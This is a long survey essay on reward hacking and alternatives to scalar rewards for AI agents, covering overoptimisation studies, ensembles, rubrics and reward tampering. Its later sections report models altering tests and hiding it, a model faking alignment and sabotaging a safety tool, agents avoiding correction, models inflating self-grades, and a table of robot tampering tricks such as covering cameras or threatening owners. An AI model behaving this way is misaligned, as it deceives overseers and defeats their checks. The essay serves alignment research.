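Most language-model agents can be given a bounded target in their instructions, but nothing in their design makes them keep to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether they keep to such targets over a long task. It gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks, with 10 trials of 100 steps each. At every step the model read the current figures and its latest rewards as text, then chose how much to consume or harvest.

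| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | One model took too little and often fell into repetitive swings; the other took too much but never exhausted the resource |
| Keep one quantity at a set point | Both models largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities at set points | Both often pushed one quantity far beyond its target; sometimes they neglected one |
| Divide a limited harvest between two goals with diminishing returns | Both often put everything into one goal; a hint to balance the two helped considerably |

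The rewards in these tasks were correct, so when a model overshot a set point, its input showed the reward falling. In one case, a model still increased its consumption at every step. The failures began after a period of success, well before the text filled the model's context window. Pihlakas and colleagues report that the models usually didn't recover.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models drift toward maximising a single objective without limit. The behaviour fits that description, but the evidence doesn't establish its cause. Language models tend to continue patterns, so a model that has just consumed 5, 6 and 7 units may choose 8 because it comes next. Pihlakas and colleagues include this among their hypotheses and call it "self-imitation drift". They also suggest that training with weighted sums of objectives may teach models to concentrate on one. Hiding a model's earlier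 choices while still showing it the current figures would help distinguish these explanations.

The size of the problem is also uncertain. The first version of *BioBlue* includes step-by-step records of failures but no count of failed trials. Pihlakas and colleagues explain that averages over trials are misleading, because failures start at different times and a model may maximize either objective without limit. A count would avoid both difficulties. The two models tested were small and from 2024, so the results may not apply to current systems.

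Pihlakas and colleagues cite two other experiments that found related failures. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong, with no clear link to when its context window filled up. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), models played slot machines and went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes.

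## Explicit goals compared with learned reward models

An instruction such as "keep this quantity at 20" is an explicit goal that anyone can read. Much of a language model's behaviour instead reflects the scores that a reward model gave its answers during training. Nobody can read a reward model's criterion directly from its weights. Researchers have found faults in reward models mainly by optimising against them.

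### Too much optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is increasingly optimised for high reward-model scores. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

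They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Best-of-n sampling leaves it alone, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and the optimised behaviour, the gold score follows

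$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α describes the early improvement and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2 (about 150 answers per prompt) and drops to 0.75 at d = 3 (about 22,000 answers). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

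Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't produce a better gold score for the same amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

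Random errors in the proxy explain only part of the curve. If true quality and error vary equally and follow bell curves, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. More optimisation would then improve the answers by less than the proxy score suggests, but it would never make them worse. The decline means that very high scores also come from answers on which the proxy's errors are more systematic.

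The pattern has held in later work. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as optimisation increases or reverses exactly once. There is therefore at most one best place to stop, but finding it requires some measure of true quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the problem, though each round helps less.

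### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average improvement Δ over the original model then has an upper limit:

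$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The M comparisons used to train a reward model cover at most 2M answers, and the best of N random draws improves only with the square root of log N. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies only about ln 2 = 0.69 nats of extra divergence. A designer who allows more risks optimising for the reward model's errors.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly worse than √log M for this proxy. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns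 diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model, and a model supplied all the preferences. They propose testing human preferences and policy training next.

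### Lowering the score when reward models disagree

One repair is to train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores. Suppose five reward models score two answers. Four give answer A a 4 and the fifth gives it −1, while all five give answer B a 2.

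| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest score | −1 | 2 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 2 |

The mean favours A, and the two cautious rules favour B. If the fifth model's low score reflects a real problem with A, the cautious rules prevent the other four models' scores from causing A to be rewarded.

In best-of-n sampling, ensembles of five reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% over single models, and by about 75% when the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, but averaging the ensemble's scores did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for drift eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate over-optimisation,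 which noticeably lowered performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic, and their evidence is closer to practice because two of their three tasks used human preferences. They compared ensembles whose members shared pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. For summaries of Reddit posts chosen by best-of-n sampling, they measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the original model's summary.

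| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90% |

More diverse ensembles helped more, but every member still shared some faults. After reinforcement learning against the separately pretrained ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long, but when the goal was factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes. The reward models all scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty for disagreement could not discourage them. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty about examples far from their training data, and optimisation pushes the language model towards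 such examples.

A newer experiment had the same outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a model's solutions to school maths problems. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but with long training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

### Where the size of the penalty comes from

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of one formula. They treat the reward r as uncertain and replace it with

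$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A large β gives a result close to the mean, and a small β gives one close to the lowest score. For answer A, β = 10 gives 2.8, β = 1 gives 0.6 and β = 0.1 gives −0.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β that sets the penalty for drift, which would give designers one fewer number to tune.

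They also derive the formula for control as inference. There, the minus signs become plus signs, and answer A gets about 3.8 at β = 1, which is above its mean. Uncertainty then encourages reckless gambles, as in the naive version of that method.

The paper contains no experiments, and the formula depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty, which an ordinary reward model does not provide. The model's training data may also record a narrow preference and an overwhelming one as the same label. The variance in the formula measures uncertainty in the reward models' scores, not how strongly anyone wants the outcome.

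*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines two sources of uncertainty, disagreement within an ensemble and disagreement among the people who supplied the judgements. The method reduced reward hacking by 93.6% in grid worlds, but grid worlds offer far fewer ways to get undeserved high scores from every judge at once than written answers do.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

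An agent can also treat a hand-written reward as uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests the robot on maps with grass and dirt, but it later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover.

The robot assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the environments she had in mind. If w is a possible set of true weights and w̃ the set she wrote down, then

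$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^\top \phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w\,]\big)$$

The vector φ(ξ) counts the features of a path ξ, such as squares of grass, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The expectation is over the paths that a robot with weights w̃ would take on the test maps. Those maps had no lava, so every weight for lava explains the designer's choice equally well.

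Suppose a detour is worth 5 and a shortcut is worth 8 plus the unknown weight of one lava square, which could be 10, 0 or −10. The shortcut is then worth 18, 8 or −2. Its average is 8, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the path with the best worst case. Here it takes the detour, which is worth 5 in every case, while the shortcut could be worth −2.

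In simple grid worlds, this robot reliably avoided lava, while one that followed the reward exactly as written often drove into it. This robot also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, because it went to a target that both sensors detected. It had more trouble when a classifier first sorted every square into familiar types, since lava could then be classified as a target.

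A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a robot uncertain about the reward will do better by asking the designer. Their method needs a list of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one, and it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which limited it to small environments.

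### Choosing goals from what a system has learned

In 2024, AI alignment researcher Seth Herd described a group of proposals for setting an AI agent's goal without relying on rewards. The system first learns about the world by any method that works, such as predicting text. People then find a suitable concept among those it has learned and make that concept its goal. Herd calls this "goals selected from learned knowledge."

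He compares the task to explaining kindness to an alien. Someone who can only show examples may teach the alien the idea of charity instead. If they could see what the alien was thinking, they could point out the right idea when it came up. If the alien knew some English, they could use the word "kindness".

Herd gives three examples. The first, by Steven Byrnes, is for agents that have one part for modelling the world and another for judging how good a thought is. Engineers would get the agent to think about human flourishing. They would then find the neurons that represent this concept and strengthen their connections to the judging part. The second, by John Wentworth, assumes that a trained network contains a general search process with a replaceable goal. Engineers would find this process and set its goal to one of the network's own concepts. The third is for agents built on language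 models, where people write the goal in ordinary language and check the agent's written reasoning.

Only the third approach is in common use. The other two need tools that can reliably identify a concept inside a network, and Wentworth's also needs the network to contain such a search process. One commenter estimated that existing methods for steering a model through its internal concepts work about 70% of the time on unfamiliar behaviours, and asked whether that was enough.

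Another commenter objected that reinforcement learning from human feedback may also select goals from learned knowledge. The mathematics gives this some support. With a penalty β for drifting from the starting model π₀, the ideal trained model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This kind of training reweights answers the model could already give, so an answer with a probability of 0 stays at 0. If two answers start with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the second has a reward 2 points higher, then at β = 1 the second answer's probability rises to 45%.

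Herd agreed with the objection but replied that the goals selected this way are poorly specified, amounting to "do things people like in these contexts." That distinction seems right. Both methods draw on existing knowledge, but with feedback nobody names the concept, and several concepts may fit the same scores. For example, a reward model that scores long summaries highly selects for something the language model could already do.

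Herd goes too far, though, when he says his approach removes the worry that a network will develop an objective of its own. A language-model agent follows a written goal because it was trained to follow instructions, often with a reward model. The written goal doesn't replace whatever else that training produced. Herd accepts that a concept may stop meaning what people intended in new situations or as the network keeps learning, so he favours goals that leave room for correction, such as doing what people mean and checking with them.

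Written goals can also be incomplete. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) argues that a prompt stands in for a user's intentions much as a reward stands in for a designer's. The user leaves out constraints that seem obvious and alternatives they have already rejected, so an agent can follow every word and still do the wrong thing. But the user can find the missing sentence and add it, which is an advantage over a reward model.

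### Reward as a cause of goals

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner questioned the assumption that an agent trained on a reward will want that reward. In his account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot receives a reward after putting away trash, training strengthens whatever made it notice the trash and pick it up. The robot may end up caring about putting away trash and having no particular interest in reward.

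Such a robot might even refuse to wirehead. It could predict that pressing its own reward button would strengthen its tendency to press the button, and that it would then leave the trash where it was. Because it cares about the trash, it would not press the button. Turner compares this to people who care about their dogs and don't want to become people who care only about a drug.

The argument holds only if the robot learns to care about trash before it discovers the button. One commenter also pointed out that engineers compare trained agents and keep the ones with the best scores, which may favour agents that do pursue reward. Turner accepts that an intelligent agent may come to value reward to some degree but expects this to be a weaker motive than the others.

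Continued selection for a proxy score is enough to cause over-optimisation, even without an agent that seeks reward. In best-of-n sampling, the language model never changes, yet the gold score falls in much the same way as in reinforcement learning.

If Turner is right, replacing one training signal with another doesn't replace the agent's goal. A progress signal or a vector reward used only in training strengthens different computations, and designers still have to find out what the agent learned to pursue. A preference distribution affects behaviour more directly because the agent plans with it. A written goal does too, to the extent that the agent has learned to follow it. Turner's argument therefore implies that when an agent uses a criterion matters as much as the criterion's form.

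### Written rubrics as rewards

Rubrics fall between explicit goals and learned reward models, since people can read their criteria but the agent receives only a reward in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a fixed list of written principles. In recent work, researchers write a separate rubric for each prompt, in areas such as medicine, science and agent tasks.

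Adding up a rubric's points can hide a serious failure, as with the medical answer that never mentioned the dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model can exploit this by meeting easier criteria instead. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for the right diagnosis and 2 for each of four easy criteria, such as a polite tone. An answer with the wrong diagnosis that meets all four easy criteria scores 8/11 = 0.73. One with the right diagnosis and two easy criteria scores 7/11 = 0.64. The designer can instead award the 7 points for the diagnosis and those two criteria only if an answer meets all three. The first answer then scores 4/11 = 0.36, and the second still scores 0.64.

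The judge can also be wrong. *MetaRubric* (2026) tested this by deleting the part of an answer that had earned a point, and found that the judge sometimes still awarded the point. Such errors matter because training often compares an answer's score with the average for the same prompt. If the average is 0.5, training reinforces an answer that scores 0.6 but deserves 0.4, when it should discourage that answer.

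*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that rubric rewards produce the same rise and fall in performance as reward models in tests on unfamiliar tasks. To counter this, it leaves out some criteria at random during training, which works like an ensemble without needing extra judges. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training. Both approaches are easier to apply to a list of criteria than to a single learned score, but neither gives the trained model a goal that people can edit. If a hospital changes its rubric after training, the model will behave as before until someone retrains it or puts the new criteria in its instructions.

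### The five approaches side by side

The table describes the usual form of each approach. A designer can combine the two, for example by training an agent with a reward model and then giving it a written goal.

| | Where the criterion is stored | When it is consulted | Who can edit it | Data it needs | How far it has been scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Weights of a separate network | Usually in training; also when choosing among answers | Engineers, by collecting judgements and retraining | Thousands of comparisons or more | Widely used for large language models |
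| Progress signal | A potential or value estimate, plus the goal it refers to | Usually in training; in Gershman's proposal, also when choosing goals | The designer, or the agent if it chooses its own goals | A rough measure of distance, or many trial completions | Simulated control tasks and maths training for language models; Gershman's version is untested |
| Preference distribution | The agent's model of what it will observe | Whenever the agent plans | The designer, by changing probabilities | Preferences, plus a given or learned model of the world | Mostly small problems; some simulated control tasks |
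| Vector reward | Separate reward functions and a rule for combining them | In training; also while acting if the agent keeps separate value estimates | The designer; sometimes users, by changing weights | A reward for each objective and a common scale or an order of priority | Mostly small simulations |
| Explicit goal | Readable text or another editable record | While the agent acts | Anyone with permission to change the record | Little for each new goal, but a system that already understands it | Common in language-model agents, without a guarantee that they follow it |

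## Do the alternatives prevent reward hacking?

Reward models fail under heavy optimisation in controlled experiments. Language models also cheat on the tests that developers use to train and evaluate them. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that leading models had altered tests and scoring code to get higher scores. An alternative to scalar reward would have to remove either the agent's opportunity to cheat or its reason to.

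### Cheating by current models

In June 2026, METR found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of these values reliable. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in another evaluation had tried to find out how they were scored.

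In the newest figures, rates of reward hacking vary widely between models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI security company that tested for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same figures. These are one company's tests, and a low rate could mean either that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. Similarly, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring, because more serious problems would probably also be visible, and said it might worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved.

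Learning to cheat can also affect a model's other behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic study from November 2025. The company's researchers took a pretrained model, told it about some ways to cheat on its rewards, and went on to train it on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it appear aligned in chat, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks.

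The researchers also varied the instructions the model received during training. Strict warnings against reward hacking led to far more misalignment than instructions that allowed it. They theorize that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. For explicit goals, this suggests that a written rule can backfire when the model is still rewarded for breaking it.

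A later Anthropic study by Qi and colleagues (August 2026) had a milder outcome, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. The researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did those things only when the researchers both told it that it would be graded and placed a visible grader in its environment.

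### Where an agent can be corrupted

All of this evidence comes from models that developers trained largely with scalar rewards, so it can't show whether another signal would have worked better. Everitt and Hutter offer a way to examine a design before anyone builds it. The designer draws a diagram of everything that affects the agent's score, including any parts of itself that the agent could change. For each item in the diagram, the designer then asks whether it could be wrong or misleading and whether the agent could interfere with it.

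Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward whenever its camera shows no dirt, and its owner can correct the reward through feedback. Most of the weaknesses below are adapted from examples by Everitt and Hutter.

| Part of the system | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the stored reward with the maximum |
| Reward function | Install an update that always gives the maximum |
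| Robot's observations | Cover the camera or look only at clean areas |
| Feedback data | Submit approving feedback in the owner's name |
| Owner | Threaten to break the owner's records unless the feedback is good |
| Owner's observations | Push the dirt under a rug before the owner looks |

Most of these weaknesses don't depend on the reward being a single number. A robot with a preference distribution, a vector reward or a written goal still stores a goal and has some evidence about whether it has met that goal, and it could tamper with either.

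Everitt and colleagues show how to remove an agent's incentive to change its reward function. The agent predicts possible futures and scores them with its current reward function. The cleaning robot would predict that if it installed an update that always gives the maximum reward, it would leave the room dirty. Its current function scores that future badly, so the robot has no reason to install the update.

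An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function can have a reason to avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past a user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles lets the agent change the rewards itself. An ordinary optimal agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects everything. An agent that uses its current reward function and anticipates that a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

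The same choice would arise for an agent with any other kind of stored goal. An agent that protects its goal from hackers may also protect it from its owner. Everitt and colleagues derive these results for ideal agents under several assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

### Covering the camera

Scoring futures with the current goal doesn't stop the robot from covering its camera, since even an unchanged reward function gives a high score to an image without dirt. Wen argues that active inference is safer because preferences such as avoiding spills belong to the agent's own model, so engineers don't have to add a penalty for each hazard. In Wen's laboratory example, the agent chooses to measure the acidity and then add the base carefully because this plan has the lowest expected free energy, 0.2, compared with 0.4 for asking a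 human and 0.6 for adding the base immediately.

But Wen defines these preferences over observations. An agent that prefers not to observe a spill can satisfy that preference by preventing the spill or by not looking at it, and moving the preference inside the agent doesn't change that.

A small calculation shows the difference between preferring an observation and preferring a state of the world. Suppose a floor has an 80% chance of being dirty, and a robot's attempt to clean it succeeds 90% of the time. The robot's log preference is 3 for clean and −3 for dirty, and its software reports a black image as clean.

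| Action | Preference about what the camera reports | Preference about the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Cover the camera | 3 | 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.8 |

The robot covers the camera if its preferences are about the camera's report, but cleans if they are about the floor itself, because it predicts that covering the camera won't remove the dirt.

Curiosity stops the robot from covering the camera only when the log preferences are fairly weak. If the robot cleans and then looks, it learns from the image whether the cleaning worked. This information adds 0.33 nats to the score for cleaning, raising it to 2.73, which is still below the 3 for covering the camera. If the log preferences were 1.5 and −1.5 instead, cleaning would score 1.53 and covering the camera 1.50, so the robot would clean.

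The designer could make the software reject black images, but the robot could then tape a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues point out that a picture in front of a camera doesn't change how the camera works, since it still shows whatever is in front of it. A rule against modifying the camera therefore wouldn't prevent this.

They analyse a more general solution, Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. In their second grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. A reward for the number of diamonds in view encourages this, but a reward based on where the agent believes the real diamonds are does not necessarily do so.

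The solution works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth and the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. For example, a cleaning robot's model might store 90% confidence that a floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1). If an updated model stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9) and nobody adjusts the reward function, the robot will be rewarded for dirty floors. Beliefs are especially hard to interpret in a neural network, where nobody has labelled the numbers.

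Active inference allows preferences over outcomes, like those of the rat in the maze, or over states, as Da Costa and colleagues defined them. However, some active inference models use the same quantity for the goal and the belief, as with the arm that moved because it predicted it was somewhere else. Suppose a cleaning robot built this way has a goal of 0 units of dirt with precision 4, and a camera with precision 1 shows 10 units. The robot's estimate is (4 × 0 + 1 × 10)/5 = 2 units, much less dirt than the camera shows. Preferences over states are safer only if the goal doesn't bias the robot's estimate of the state.

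### Other ways to game the goal

Some alternatives to scalar reward also create opportunities for reward hacking that an ordinary reward for a clean room would not. The table separates behavior that researchers have observed in agents from behavior inferred only from the formulas.

| Trick | Design at risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling the camera or the person watching | Any design that scores observations | Observed: a robot hand learned to look as if it was holding an object, as Everitt and Hutter recount |
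| Making a mess and cleaning it up | Progress signals that count only gains | Observed in a similar form: the bicycle that rode in circles |
| Choosing easy goals | Agents that choose their own goals | Related case: a game-playing agent let itself be killed to avoid a harder level, also recounted by Everitt and Hutter |
| Lowering its expectations | Expected prediction error | Inferred from the formula |
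| Reducing the precision of a hard goal | Hierarchies that learn the weights of their goals | Inferred from the formula |

A robot that earns 1 point for each unit of dirt it removes can repeatedly tip over a bin and earn 10 points for cleaning up the 10 units that spill. Potential-based shaping prevents this by subtracting 10 points for each spill. But if the potential depends on how much dirt the camera shows, covering the camera when it shows 10 units also earns 10 points. Shaping makes the gains and losses cancel, but it doesn't ensure that the potential reflects how much dirt is really there.

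A robot that chooses its own tasks and is rewarded for the share it completes can score 100% by picking ten rooms that are already clean. Gershman's signal avoids this by giving a score of 0 to success that the robot fully expects. It works less well if the robot underestimates its chance of success, because a trivial task may then score highly.

This raises the question of whether a robot could profit by lowering its expectations on purpose. Suppose it expects 0.7 from cleaning a room, always gets 0.7 when it tries, and moves its estimate halfway to each new result. If it deliberately fails once, its prediction error is −0.7 and its estimate drops to 0.35. The next successes produce errors of 0.35, 0.175, 0.0875 and so on, which add up to 0.7. The total gain is 0. In general, if η is the share of each error that the robot adds to its estimate, the errors add up to

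$$\sum_t \delta_t = \frac{\hat V_{\text{end}} - \hat V_{\text{start}}}{\eta}$$

A robot whose estimate returns to its starting point has therefore gained nothing. With discounting, it loses, because the failure comes first. If the designer counted only positive errors, however, the robot would gain 0.7 from each deliberate failure. If the robot could erase its memory and reset its estimate to 0, it would gain 0.7 + 0.35 + 0.175 + …, or 1.4, without having to fail. Gershman's rule holds the estimate fixed while the agent compares policies, which prevents the agent from planning either trick. Scoring futures with the current reward function similarly removes the incentive to change that function.

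Precision offers a subtler way to avoid hard work. If a goal is a bell curve with precision Π, the surprise of missing it by e is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\Pi e^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\ln \Pi$$

An agent that adjusts Π to minimise this surprise arrives at Π = 1/e². This is sensible for a sensor, since readings that are usually wrong by a large amount should carry little weight. But a robot that treated its goals the same way would give a precision of 4 to a hallway where it usually misses its target by 0.5, and only 0.028 to a greasy kitchen where it misses by 6. The hallway would count 144 times as much, and the robot would neglect the kitchen because it is hard to clean.

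Pezzulo and colleagues avoid this problem by having a separate hierarchy set the precision of goals according to the agent's needs. The designer still has to ensure that the robot can't influence those precisions and doesn't learn them from its own failures.

### Models that grade their own work

Gershman's agent measures its results against its own estimates, and other designs let an agent decide whether it has reached a goal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) is the closest test of what can go wrong. Africa and Ting begin with an agent whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on observations. Some of its actions, which they call task-focused, affect these observations only by changing the world.

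They then assume that in every state the agent can also take an action that manipulates the observation and always produces a reward of 1, while no task-focused action has an expected reward above some r_task < 1. An agent that manipulates at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest possible total. If it takes a task-focused action now and manipulates from then on, its expected total is at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The two totals differ only in the first step, so manipulating now is better by at least 1 − r_task, which is positive.

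With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.8, an agent that manipulates at every step collects 10. An agent that works honestly for one step and then manipulates collects at most 9.8, and one that always works honestly collects at most 8.

The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, which are useful as a list of what a designer could change. It no longer holds if manipulation has a downside for the agent or is sometimes unavailable, or if honest work can earn the full reward. It also applies only to agents that maximise. An agent with an aspiration of 0.8 could meet it honestly and would gain nothing by manipulating instead. But manipulation could also help it reach 0.8, so it would still need a safety criterion to choose between the two.

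Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run had 500 rounds that cycled through 100 examples, and the experiment had three conditions.

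| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The external score |
| Honest | Yes | The external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

When Llama wrote summaries in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average self-assigned grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for the other tasks.

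Llama mostly abandoned the tasks when it could set its own reward. Mistral still reached 0.75 accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can do useful work and exploit its reward at the same time.

The Honest condition is the most informative comparison, because those models also graded themselves but gained nothing by inflating the grade. The gap between 0.92 and 0.55 is therefore a better estimate of the effect of controlling the reward than 0.92 alone. Some of the 0.55 may come from how ROUGE measures quality. A good summary that uses different words from the reference can score low, which makes a reasonable grade look inflated. The Honest condition also did not train the models to grade accurately.

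The test also made reward hacking easy. In the Selfgrade condition, the reward didn't depend on the answer, so the models had no incentive to improve their work. Most proposals for self-assessment include some check against the outside world. Gershman's progress signal, for example, includes a reward for being in the goal state, so an agent can't raise its score just by declaring success. This doesn't work if the agent also decides whether it is in the goal state.

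Africa and Ting conclude that separating self-grades from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate them in models of the size they tested. They warn that this separation may not be enough for a more capable model, which could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it. They tested only two models and a very simple form of manipulation.

### Conflicting and uncertain preferences

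A researcher mentored by Richard Ngo has suggested that people avoid some kinds of self-deception because their preferences conflict. In one example, Alice wants to feel successful, and she could protect that feeling by applying only to a university sure to accept her. But she also cares whether a friend sees her as successful, and guilt about taking the easy option leads her to apply to a better one. Neither preference is a perfect measure of success, but together they make her more successful than the first would alone.

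In the proposed model, a person acts on one randomly chosen set of preferences at a time. This would be a poor safeguard for a cleaning robot. Suppose the robot acts only on its camera's report 30% of the time and only on its owner's satisfaction otherwise. If it can permanently disable the camera, it has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of doing so within ten decisions. Requiring every action to be acceptable under both preferences would prevent this, provided the same trick doesn't satisfy both. Diverse reward models offer similar protection, but they may all reward the same fault.

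One reader objected that people often do deceive themselves in this way, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing. The researcher agreed that self-deception is common but said the puzzle was why people don't take it to a fatal extreme. Another reader questioned the claim that active inference treats all preferences as fixed, arguing that in a hierarchical agent only the deepest preferences, such as those for body temperature, need to be fixed.

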